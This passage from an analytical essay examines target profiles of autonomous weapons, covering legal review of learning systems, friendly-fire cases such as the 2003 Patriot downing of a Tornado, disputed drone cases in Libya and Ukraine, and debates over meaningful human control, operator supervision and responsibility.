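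A more serious defence would be to test the learning process itself. Reviewers could set a maximum breadth and run many simulated missions to see whether the profile ever exceeds it. The earlier arithmetic for tests without a failure would still apply, but each of the 3,000 trials would now be a whole mission. If each mission included 300 civilian vehicles, the test would involve 900,000 encounters, almost certainly in simulation. The ICRC warned in 2019 that simulations generally cannot replicate real surroundings, even for simple tasks. The order of encounters also matters, so a simulation would need realistic traffic as well as realistic vehicles.

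In its 2025 paper, the ICRC considers a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning can change how it functions after an attack begins, so that it applies force in ways its user did not foresee. The law prohibits such weapons outright, so a proper legal review should reject them. The paper raises a similar concern about complex swarms, whose behaviour people can predict only as a range of probabilities.

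Reviewers may not all reach that conclusion. Each state conducts its own reviews and considers only existing law, and Moyes notes that no explicit rule covers a weapon that develops its own profile. One state could therefore reject a weapon that another approves. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires, which is one reason it wants a treaty.

### Frequent updates

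Having people update target profiles avoids the problem of a profile changing in flight, but frequent updates can still overwhelm a review process designed for weapons that stay the same for years. If an army changes its target library every week, the ICRC's test could in principle require a weekly review, because each change affects what the weapon will strike.

An enemy can change its radar signals, and new civilian vehicles appear on the roads. A profile that is never updated therefore also becomes less accurate, so refusing updates would not be safer.

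A sensible approach would distinguish between kinds of update. Adding one radar signal to a written library does not change the other entries, and a specialist can check whether any civilian transmitter uses a similar signal. Reviewers could approve a procedure for such additions in advance. Retraining a neural network is much harder to contain, because it can change which objects the network classifies as targets in ways the engineers did not intend. For example, retraining the network to recognise a new tank might also make it match a model of lorry that it used to reject.

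Small risks add up when updates are frequent. If each update has a 2% chance of broadening the profile unnoticed, the chance that at least one of 50 weekly updates does so is about 64%, assuming the risks are independent. Running every new version on a fixed set of test images would catch some of these faults with little effort. But engineers who see the results each week may fit the network to those images, so reviewers would also need images that the engineers have not seen.

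Updates by people could still provide much of the benefit of learning on a mission. A weapon could record sensor data without changing its profile, and people could correct the labels afterwards and test a new version before the next launch. According to PAX, Poland proposed something similar in 2019, when it spoke of "human parenting" to supervise how a weapon learns. Poland also suggested that the result might be more predictable than a human being. This approach is slower than learning on a mission, since the weapon cannot adapt until it or its data return. Commanders would also have to know which version each weapon carries, because two drones of the same model launched on the same morning could have different target profiles.

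## Unintended engagements by weapons in service

By far the best-documented unintended engagements involve landmines. The ICRC notes that armed forces have used them much less restrictively than other autonomous weapons, with unacceptable humanitarian consequences. Far fewer public cases involve more elaborate weapons. Perhaps the clearest official finding that a target profile was too broad concerns an American Patriot missile battery that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003.

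### The Patriot and the Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry, reports that as the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The battery sent the object an electronic identification query and received no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

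The Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply from an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) transponder, a device that answers coded queries. The Board called the criteria "very broad" because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The descending Tornado met these criteria. The Board counted their breadth among the causes of the accident and wanted "much tauter" criteria that covered only the threat Iraq was known to pose.

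This was an unusually good opportunity to narrow a profile. Iraq presumably did not have some of the worldwide missile types, so removing them would have reduced the battery's protection only slightly, provided the intelligence on Iraq was right. However, the Board did not say that tighter criteria would definitely have excluded the Tornado.

It was more certain that an encrypted reply from the IFF transponder would have prevented both the classification and the attack, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a loss of power. The aircraft therefore matched the profile partly because a component on board had failed. Article 36 objected to exclusion profiles on similar grounds, because they protect only those who can make themselves recognisable.

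The Board named eight contributory factors in all. Besides the criteria and the Tornado's faulty IFF, there were six others:

| Factor | What the Board found |
|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to stop the crew from firing on a friendly aircraft in self-defence. |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and not on false alarms. |
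| Isolation of the battery | Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. |
| The battery's IFF procedures | The battery lacked the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all Coalition aircraft used. |
| Routing and airspace control | The Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered the positions of the Patriot batteries. |
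| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without a working IFF was misleading. |

The Board did not rank these causes, and some may have mattered less than others. For example, the Board thought the missing codes had made the accident more likely, but if the Tornado's whole IFF system had lost power, the aircraft could not have answered in the unencrypted mode either.

The Board also called the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that the crew were largely cut off from their headquarters. The crew decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous engagement in the sense used here. The Patriot worked more like a decision-support tool with a broad profile. The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

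American investigators emphasised different causes. According to the Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the failed transponder had led the Patriot to misidentify the jet, and that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British Board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but also faulted the rules themselves.

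The Ministry's summary sets out eight recommendations, mostly about the Tornado's IFF and coordinating the use of airspace. None would narrow the criteria used by the Patriot, an American system. The closest is a request that British liaison officers follow up on what the US did after its own investigation.

After the Tornado, a Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft that year, killing Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Two such losses in one war make it harder to treat the first as a freak combination of faults.

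### Phalanx guns and the wrong radar echo

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired towards the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri had just released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that ships use to draw missiles away. GulfLINK's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, the US Defense Department's account, says the gun was in automatic mode when it "malfunctioned" and fired a quick burst at the chaff. The Missouri was two to three miles away, and its former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit it. One passed through a thin metal bulkhead and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

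GulfLINK places the burst during a real attack, in which a British destroyer shot down an Iraqi anti-ship missile. The defence news site TWZ, in *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, places it during a false alarm in the afternoon. According to TWZ, the real attack came before dawn, and the Jarrett did not fire then because the missile was outside its gun's range. In the afternoon, the crew of a second British destroyer saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned the other ships of a likely missile. The Missouri released chaff, and the Jarrett's gun, already in automatic mode, locked on to the cloud and fired.

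The accounts also suggest different causes. TWZ does not mention a malfunction, so in its version the chaff may have matched the gun's target profile. This is plausible because chaff is designed to fool radars. But Phalanx is supposed to fire only at objects on course to hit its ship, and a drifting cloud should not normally qualify. Neither account explains how the chaff passed that test, so it remains unclear whether the profile was too broad or the gun was faulty.

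In either version, one ship's decoys set off another ship's gun. The ICRC lists unforeseen interactions with other weapon systems among the dangers of using autonomous weapons in war. The rounds also hit the Missouri, which had not matched the target profile but was in the line of fire. A weapon can therefore endanger more than the objects that match its profile.

The Jarrett's crew could hardly have stopped such a short burst. They had a better chance to prevent it earlier, by taking the gun out of automatic mode because a friendly ship was within range. That would have been a difficult choice if they believed a missile was coming.

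In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American A-6 Intruder that was towing a radar-reflecting banner as a practice target. The crew had aimed at the aircraft instead of the banner, and the gun set the plane's engines on fire, as TWZ describes in *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane Was Actually Not So Long Ago*. Both airmen survived. The sky was clear, so poor visibility was not to blame. An aircraft and the banner behind it move along much the same path at the same speed, so they would be hard to tell apart using a profile based on movement. The gun fired 50 rounds a second, which left very little time to correct the error.

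Navies have also shot at their own aircraft for reasons that have little to do with a target profile. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 Super Hornet over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. In *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, TWZ attributes both incidents to several factors. The ship's group had been in the Red Sea for only a week and had launched its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen hours before. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles earlier than the crew had expected, which added to the crew's stress.

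### What the UN panel established in Libya

Many news reports in 2021 suggested that an autonomous weapon had hunted people for the first time. They relied on a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored violations of the arms embargo. The report described an offensive that began in March 2020, in which forces of the UN-backed government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. According to the Panel, Haftar's supply convoys and retreating forces had been the prey of uncrewed combat aircraft or of "lethal autonomous weapons systems", for which it gave the Kargu-2 as an example, along with other loitering munitions.

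The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone with four rotors. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision, software that recognises objects in camera images. Its manufacturer, STM, says the drone uses machine learning to respond to targets such as vehicles and people.

The Panel found that Turkey had supplied the drone in breach of the embargo. It also stated that the weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. If that is right, they could have attacked without a human choosing the target.

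But the Panel did not say that any particular strike happened this way. The "or" in its sentence leaves open which weapons attacked which convoys, and the Panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), an analysis published by the Lieber Institute, also stresses that the Panel did not say for certain that such systems killed people. The Panel did write of "significant casualties", but the phrase directly follows a sentence about Haftar's Russian-made air-defence systems and seems to refer to those. A news article in The Verge took it to mean his troops.

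*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for the ICRC's online casebook, reprints The Verge's interviews with two researchers who disagreed about the evidence. Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the drones could operate autonomously but said we do not necessarily know that they did. He added that the fighting also involved long-range missiles and howitzers, so it is hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

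The Turkish side denied the reports. TURDEF's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes an official as saying that Turkey's armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order to attack. According to the EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive said that the drone needs an operator to press a button. Both men had an obvious interest in denying the reports, but the Panel published little that would refute what they said.

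The Libya case is therefore disputed evidence that an autonomous weapon attacked people, and even weaker evidence of an unintended engagement. The attackers presumably meant to hit Haftar's convoys and fighters, and the Panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had mistaken something else for them.

### Machine-vision drones in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have a strong reason to use machine vision, because radio jamming can cut a drone off from the pilot who would otherwise find and follow its target. *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes AI that helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their routes under jamming.

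A drone with machine vision is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, because the software might only mark objects on the pilot's screen or follow one the pilot has already chosen.

Ukrainian troops seem to use machine vision in more than one way. Martyshchenko's *"Found It, Hit It"*, a report for Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, quotes an enthusiastic description of software that detects a target from a kilometre away, before the person can see it, and marks it with a small square. That software could still leave the decision to the pilot, but the headline says the drone finds and hits its target "without an operator".

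The most serious public allegation concerns a small, winged Russian drone that crashed in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It was heading for a petrol station but hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of New York Times reporting, says that Ukrainian investigators examined this wreck and those from several other attacks. The investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the drone's final target.

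*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small computer that can run image-recognition software, and unencrypted, still readable object-recognition code were found. The module is not on sale in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

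The investigators work for one side in the war. The computer alone would not prove their case, because a drone could use the same hardware to follow a target that a pilot had chosen. Readable code is much better evidence because it could show whether the drone needed a pilot's confirmation, which types of object it was looking for and how high a score it required. But the profile is probably learned, so the code would not show directly what else in the city might match it.

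Even if the Ukrainian account is correct, this was not clearly a mistaken match. The drone may have recognised the type of object that its users wanted it to attack, and it killed the three people because it hit a wall on the way. An attack on a petrol station raises legal questions, but they would also arise with a human pilot. Calling this a false positive would require evidence that the drone's users had not meant it to strike petrol stations.

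Neither army appears to publish a list of the object types that its drones may strike without confirmation. Political pressure to do so may also be weak. The title of an article by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media asks, *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*

### Why so few cases come to light

In all of these cases except Libya and Zaporizhzhia, the victims belonged to the same armed forces as the people who fired, or to an ally. Such cases are probably overrepresented because they are easier to investigate. The board that investigated the Tornado's loss had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries, and the US Army shared what it knew. Investigators on the other side of a war rarely get such help. When a weapon hits a civilian car in enemy territory, the people who know its settings have little reason to publish them, and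 whoever finds the wreck usually can't determine them.

The known cases are a poor sample because they mostly involve aircraft and ships, whereas the greatest concern about broad target profiles is for civilians on the ground.

They also do not show how often such errors occur. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many objects each weapon encountered, how many unintended ones matched its target profile, and how often a crew stopped the weapon in time. A false match that someone catches may leave no public record. The incidents therefore cannot show whether autonomous modes are more or less dangerous than manual firing by crews.

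The cause is often uncertain too. Of the cases with an identifiable mistake, only the Tornado inquiry explicitly blamed the breadth of the criteria, and it also named seven other factors. The case still shows that a profile can be too broad for a particular war even when it accurately describes missiles that exist somewhere in the world.

### More target types in more places

The ICRC has long warned that armed forces want to use autonomous weapons more widely. In August 2021 it told the GGE that these weapons were still "highly constrained in their use", mostly limited to certain military objects in restricted areas without civilians. But it saw military interest in using them against a wider range of targets, over larger areas, for longer and with less supervision, including in cities.

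Its October 2025 position paper describes much the same practice, adding that many of the weapons are fixed in place. It repeats the warning about more target types and situations of use, citing the development of "offensive" weapons such as loitering munitions. The other trends it lists are swarms, greater autonomy and the rapid integration of AI into targeting.

The ICRC presents these as trends in military interest and investment, not as a count of weapons in use. The five sources it cites include some already discussed above, such as Kayser's survey of ten weapons and the UN Panel's disputed paragraph on Libya. The trends are plausible, since several manufacturers already advertise weapons that recognise vehicles or people. It is much harder to tell how often armed forces let such weapons strike those targets without a person's approval.

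If the Ukrainian investigators are right about the Zaporizhzhia drone, Russia sent a mobile weapon towards a city full of civilians and let software choose the final target. That would be a clear departure from the practice described in the position paper nine months earlier.

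## Why broad profiles are said to weaken human control

The user of an autonomous weapon chooses the target profile, place and time, but not the individual object it strikes. Campaigners and governments disagree about whether this amounts to control because they differ on what control requires.

### Three accounts of control

According to Hua, Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy. Roff and Moyes later listed its elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and the user should have accurate information about the intended outcome and the context of use. People should be able to act and intervene in time, and someone should be legally responsible for the result. Roff and Moyes want a person to make a legal judgement about each attack. They worry that people who make decisions only for a whole campaign will know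 too little about the place and time of a strike to predict its outcome.

When Moyes applied these ideas to target profiles in 2019, the most demanding requirement became that the commander know what in the area will match the profile, including things nobody wants to hit. Article 36 accepts that commanders need not know the exact sensor values that trigger the weapon. But they do need to know the practical consequences of those values, so testers have to find these out and tell them.

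PAX sets three similar conditions: understanding the weapon, understanding the context and being able to limit the weapon. Kayser and Pletsch add that the user should be able to predict an attack's effects and explain them afterwards. They want to prohibit any weapon whose functioning makes one of the three conditions impossible to meet. Similarly, seven states wrote in 2022 that developers, commanders and operators should understand a weapon well enough to predict and explain its behaviour.

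The American standard is looser. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that their users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon.

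The directive also has more concrete requirements. Training must teach operators the system's limitations in realistic conditions. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for further input. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, it must be tested again. But the directive does not apply to mines, which have some of the crudest profiles.

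Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for leaving ambiguities in the 2012 version unresolved. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a draft defence bill from June 2026 would put the directive's wording into law by requiring personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not spell out what that judgement would look like.

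The three accounts are closer in practice than they sound. Suppose a weapon's target profile is a hot engine, and a commander sends it into a town without knowing that taxis match the profile. Article 36 and PAX would say the commander lacked control. The American directive would probably count against this use too, since training should have taught the commander about the taxis. The accounts differ more over a commander who knows that one in 200 civilian vehicles will match the profile but doesn't know which kinds. Article 36 would want the commander to know more before the launch, while the American standard would allow officials to decide that this much knowledge was appropriate.

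### The argument in steps

The case against broad profiles, put together mainly from Moyes and from Kayser and Pletsch, runs roughly as follows:

1. To control an attack, a person has to judge it before it happens.
2. To judge it, the person has to foresee what could trigger force.
3. Broad, multiple or opaque profiles prevent that foresight.
4. Such profiles therefore remove human control, even when the weapon works exactly as designed.

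If a commander loses control of a weapon because it is faulty, better engineering might solve the problem. But if a commander can also lose control of a weapon that works perfectly, making it more reliable will not help.

The conclusion as stated is too strong, though, because foresight comes in degrees. A user who can foresee most of what will match a profile has lost some control but not all of it. The argument supports the claim that broad profiles weaken human control much better than the claim that they remove it.

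### Is control only a means to lawful results?

Hua disputes the first premise. If control is meant to make attacks lawful and spare civilians, it is useful only when it does so, and machine learning may make it unnecessary or even harmful. A learning system could process far more intelligence than human analysts can, and update its plans without waiting for people to pass information up and down a chain of command. Requiring a person to approve each attack might only slow the attack down or make it worse.

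Hua's alternative is the test described earlier, predictable compliance with the law, which builds on a proposal by the legal scholar Alan Schuller. Under this test, a weapon that passes needs no further human control during the mission.

This is a serious objection to requiring human approval of every strike, but a much weaker defense of broad profiles. Nobody can predict whether a weapon will comply with the law without predicting what it will strike. Schuller's test therefore still requires foresight, though not control during the mission. A weapon whose matches are unforeseeable would fail both his test and Article 36's.

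Other critics argue that how people decide to use force matters, as well as the results. Boulanin and colleagues call this process-driven ethics and contrast it with results-driven ethics, which asks whether a weapon increases or reduces the risks to civilians. In the process-driven view, someone has to make the decision as a moral agent, answer for it and recognise the humanity of those it affects. A person can also show mercy by holding fire when the law would permit a strike. An autonomous weapon removes that possibility unless an operator has the time and means to intervene.

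The two views can conflict. Suppose human crews wrongly hit 5 civilian vehicles in every 100 attacks and an autonomous weapon hits 3. Someone who cares only about results should prefer the weapon, if that rate holds where the army will use it. Someone who cares about the process might still prefer the crews.

But the process-driven view is a poor basis for objecting to broad profiles in particular. Applied strictly, it requires a person to reason about every use of force. Boulanin and colleagues note that this would rule out almost all uses of autonomous weapons, except perhaps against uninhabited military objects such as missiles and drones. It would rule out a narrow profile for tanks along with a broad one for vehicles. To explain why breadth matters, critics need to appeal to results, or at least to the user's ability to foresee them.

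Another challenge comes from Ekelhof (2018), who argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that the debate looks too much at the weapon and too little at the control people exercise during the long process before its use. She attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty military practitioners. In the NATO process she describes, political leaders approve broad sets of targets before the military cycle starts. Staff then set objectives, analyse and vet possible targets, prioritise them and choose a suitable means for each. By one estimate she cites, intelligence personnel do 85 to 90% of the work. Autonomous technology could reduce human control over this process, but it could also increase it by giving people a better picture of the battlefield.

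Ekelhof's account supports the first premise in one respect, since nearly all of this judgement happens before an attack. It also shows that a weapon can strike without further human intervention and still carry out a decision that many people have examined. However, the vetting she describes works best when there is a particular object to vet. If a weapon will search a district for supply lorries, staff can establish that military supply lorries are worth attacking, but they cannot examine the lorry it will find. This may matter little if the profile is narrow, because most matching objects will resemble what the staff had in mind. If the profile is broad, the category they spent weeks vetting may make up only a tenth of the matches.

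States have not settled how direct human control must be. In 2025 the GGE considered whether people could exercise control more indirectly, before a system selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Shortly before the group adopted its final report in September 2026, Turkey told a United Nations session that the report's references to control and human judgement neither created a new legal standard nor required constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

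### Shells, soldiers and sufficient understanding

The second premise may demand more foresight than commanders have with ordinary weapons. An artillery officer knows that shells scatter but not exactly where each will land. A commander who sends out a patrol does not know whom the soldiers will shoot. If they can still judge their attacks in advance, it is unclear why the user of an autonomous weapon should need to foresee everything that might match its target profile.

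Artillery is the weaker of the two comparisons. Shells land around a place that someone has chosen, so the officer knows where to look for civilians. If nearly all the shells land within 100 metres of the aim point, the ground at risk is about 0.03 square kilometres. A loitering munition that searches a square of 5 by 5 kilometres could strike anywhere in 25 square kilometres, about 800 times as much ground. Boulanin and colleagues accept that all weapons are subject to the "fog of war", but consider it fundamentally different when the user does not choose the target, time or location.

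The broader the profile, the more a commander has to know about the area the weapon searches. If only air-defence radars match, the commander needs to know about the few places where a radar might be. If any hot engine matches, the commander needs to know about every road and car park in the area, and an army can't always gather that much information before a mission.

The comparison with soldiers is harder to dismiss. Commanders cannot inspect a soldier's brain any more than they can inspect a neural network, and soldiers misidentify targets too. But a soldier looks at the particular person or vehicle before firing, and may notice something that wasn't in the briefing. The soldier also has a legal duty and can be held responsible for the shot. The commander can therefore leave part of the judgement to the soldier. With an autonomous weapon, nobody makes that later judgement, so the commander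 must be able to foresee everything that needs judging at the start. Commanders can do without foresight of each object only when another person will exercise judgement at the time of the strike.

A more modest version of the objection is that functional understanding is enough. Kayser and Pletsch themselves use the comparison with a driver who does not understand the engine. When states were discussing the GGE's text, one delegation similarly told the United Nations that what matters is that a system is predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement.

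This seems right, and most critics of broad profiles could accept it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes tests in realistic and varied surroundings as essential to meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots likewise treats an adequate understanding of a system's effects in context as a key part of such control. The disagreement is over how much understanding is adequate.

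An average match rate may not be enough for a commander to judge an attack. Suppose an area has 10 civilian buses carrying 30 people each and 290 civilian cars carrying an average of 1.5 people. Two profiles each match 1.5 of these vehicles on average. If the first profile matches buses and cars at the same rate, the matching vehicles contain about 4 people on average. If the second matches only buses, they contain 45. A commander who knew only the overall rate would consider the two profiles equally dangerous. The commander would need a rate for each common kind of vehicle, which requires far more testing than a single overall figure.

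The ICRC sets a stricter standard, under which users must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, whatever triggers it, over the whole area and period of use. Whether the law demands that much is a separate question, but the number of possible strikes grows as the profile matches more things.

### Broad, multiple and opaque profiles

The third premise groups together profiles that affect foresight in different ways.

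A user may be able to foresee what a weapon with a broad target profile could strike. In the earlier example of a mine on a farm road, the user knows about the tractors but cannot use the mine against tanks without endangering tractors too. In PAX's terms, the user may understand the weapon and the context but cannot limit the weapon enough. The user still has one important form of control, the choice not to use the mine.

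When several target types are active, the user can foresee the possible outcomes but not which of them will occur. This loss of foresight matters only if some of those outcomes would be unacceptable, so it is of little concern to the crew of a missile-defence gun.

The claim that broad profiles weaken human control applies best to opaque profiles. Moyes notes that a learned profile may match on features that, to a human, don't resemble anything important about the target. A user of a tank profile then can't work out what else will match it by thinking about what looks like a tank.

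The argument would therefore be stronger if its third premise were that control over an attack requires both foreseeing what could trigger force and being able to prevent the unacceptable cases. Opaque profiles mainly undermine foresight, while the main problem with broad ones is that they make unacceptable cases harder to prevent. A profile that is both broad and opaque is worst, because a user who does not know that it is broad has no reason not to use the weapon.

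### Open sea and city

Even this version is open to the objection that an empty area can make up for a poor profile. Two invented cases help test it.

In the first case, a weapon will strike any large ship, and its user activates it over a stretch of open sea with four enemy warships and no civilian traffic. In the second, a weapon has the narrow vehicle profile from earlier examples, and its user activates it in a city with 20 military and 3,000 civilian vehicles. As before, the weapon is equally likely to strike any object that matches its profile.

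| | Open sea | City |
|---|---|---|
| Intended matches | 4 | 16 |
| Unintended matches | 0 | 15 |
| Unintended share | 0% | 48% |
| Unintended share after four more civilian ships or vehicles arrive | 50% | 48% |

The crude ship profile leaves its user with more control, because the user can foresee that any strike will hit a warship and can judge the attack on that basis. The user in the city has a far more discriminating weapon, but can foresee only that about half the matches will be civilian vehicles somewhere in the traffic.

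Boulanin and colleagues reach a similar result without the arithmetic. They think it may be reasonable to assume that every match is a lawful target when the profile covers only objects, such as naval vessels, whose military nature will not change during the mission. They argue that where civilians are concentrated, a user can't foresee the weapon's effects from planning assumptions alone and needs other controls, such as live supervision and tighter limits on time and area.

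At sea, the user's control depends entirely on the area staying empty. As the last row of the table shows, four merchant ships would make the weapon there as indiscriminate as the one in the city, where four more vehicles make almost no difference. But the user at sea usually gets more warning. A merchant ship travelling at 15 knots takes nearly two hours to cover 50 kilometres, so a user with good radar coverage has time to switch the weapon off, whereas a van travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in a minute.

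No unintended object in this stretch of sea matches the ship profile, so the profile is not broad there, even though its criteria are crude. The case is therefore consistent with the claim that broad profiles weaken control, but it refutes the simpler claim that crude criteria always do. A ban on crude criteria would prohibit the weapon at sea and permit the one in the city, which seems backwards if the aim is to preserve control.

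A perfect profile would not settle the city case either. Even if the weapon matched only military vehicles and never made a mistake, its user would not know whether the vehicle it struck would be alone in a yard or next to a queue outside a bakery. A profile describes the target and usually leaves out its surroundings, so even the narrowest one cannot give the user all the foresight needed to judge an attack.

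### Whether an operator can catch the errors

The other way to compensate is to have someone watch the weapon and stop it when it picks the wrong object. Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that all existing autonomous weapons except mines operated under some form of human supervision. They also consider it well documented that people supervise autonomous systems poorly, because their attention wanders and automation makes them less aware of the situation.

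*Automation bias*, or over-trust, is the tendency to assume that an automated system is right. Operators pay less attention to a system the more reliable they believe it is. The risk is greatest when they have several tasks to do or several machines to watch.

*Under-trust*, the opposite tendency, usually develops when a system is known for false alarms or has a confusing display. Operators then ignore useful information or override the system without good reason. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner that the American warship USS Vincennes shot down in 1988.

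*Out-of-the-loop* problems arise when an operator who has had little to do must suddenly take over, and may not understand what is happening quickly enough to react well. Boulanin and colleagues attribute the two Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003 to this problem. They quote the commander in charge, who asked afterwards how to stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The British inquiry into one of those incidents also found that crews' training had taught them to trust the system, which sounds more like automation bias.

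Boulanin and colleagues describe these effects without giving rates. Their account is good evidence that supervisors miss errors, but a commander could not tell from it whether an operator would catch half of a weapon's unintended matches or nearly all of them. Much of the experience they cite also comes from aviation and air defence. Looking for a civilian lorry in a drone's video feed is a rather different task and could be easier or harder.

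In the earlier examples, the narrow profile among 300 civilian vehicles had an unintended share of about 9%. The table shows what proportion of unintended strikes an operator would have to stop to reduce the unintended share to that level in other situations, assuming the operator never stops an intended strike.

| Situation | Intended matches | Unintended matches | Unintended strikes the operator must stop |
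|---|---|---|---|
| Broad profile, 300 civilian vehicles | 19 | 180 | 99% |
| Three target types, 300 civilian vehicles | 32 | 37.5 | 92% |
| Narrow profile, 3,000 civilian vehicles | 16 | 15 | 90% |

These rates are hard to meet for people whose attention wanders, and they rise if an operator who trusts the system too little also stops intended strikes. In the last row, stopping half of the intended strikes would raise the required rate from 90% to 95%.

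The research suggests that the type of mistake an operator makes may depend on the profile. With the broad profile in the first row, nine matches in ten are wrong. The operator is unlikely to become complacent, but may stop trusting the weapon and reject real targets too. If a weapon is wrong only once in a hundred matches, the operator will see so few errors that they may miss the next one. A good but imperfect profile could therefore produce fewer errors but make each one harder to catch. This is an inference from the general findings, and nobody seems to have tested it on autonomous weapons.

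A broader profile also produces more matches, which leaves the operator less time to assess each one. If an operator watches ten drones and each finds a match every five minutes, the operator has to assess a new match every 30 seconds on average. More time may not help if the operator sees only the blurred heat image that misled the weapon. Supervision works best when the operator has independent information, such as a second camera or a report from troops nearby.

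What the weapon does when its operator does nothing also matters. A distracted operator causes a missed target if the weapon needs approval to fire, but can let it kill civilians if it fires unless someone objects. Requiring approval for each strike would remove that danger, but the weapon would no longer be autonomous in the sense used here, and it would lose its advantages of acting quickly and operating under radio jamming.

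Hua, citing the philosopher Andreas Matthias, adds that meaningful intervention is impossible when a machine has better information than its operator or works too fast to follow. Hua takes this as a reason to stop insisting on human approval, but it is an equally good reason not to rely on an operator to make up for a broad profile. A supervisor may have enough time and information to oversee a slow weapon over a quiet area properly, but a broad profile is also least likely to cause problems there.

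### Responsibility for unforeseen matches

Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the GGE in March that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. The concern is that if a weapon strikes something its user could not have foreseen, blaming the user may be unfair, and there may be nobody else to blame.

Hua describes how this could happen under international criminal law, which deals with individual guilt for the most serious violations. People are generally responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, someone who did not intend a consequence is normally responsible only if they were aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. Hua concludes that no human could be held responsible if a learning weapon failed in a way that nobody could have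 foreseen.

But even if a user did not know what would match the profile, that user or someone else might have been able to find out. Article 36 considers it "wholly unsatisfactory" for commanders to excuse the destruction of civilian vehicles by saying they did not know the profile covered them. That is plainly right if the information was in the manual or the commander could have got it by asking. If developers tested the weapon only on tanks and told commanders it struck only tanks, most of the blame seems to belong to the developers and the officials who accepted the test.

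A learned profile can match a model of lorry that nobody thought to include, even after competent people have tested the profile thoroughly. This case is difficult because the commander could not have foreseen that this lorry would match, but anyone who understands such profiles can foresee that something unexpected will match sooner or later. If each strike has an independent 5% chance of hitting an unintended object, the probability of at least one such hit in 100 strikes is over 99%, so a commander who plans that many can be practically certain of hitting something unintended without knowing what it will be.

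It seems reasonable to hold people morally responsible for taking that risk, even if they could not have foreseen the particular result, because they chose to use a weapon with gaps in its testing in a place where those gaps might matter. This does not settle whether they are criminally guilty. They can know that some unintended hit is likely over a campaign without knowing that a particular attack will kill civilians, and incidental civilian deaths are not always unlawful.

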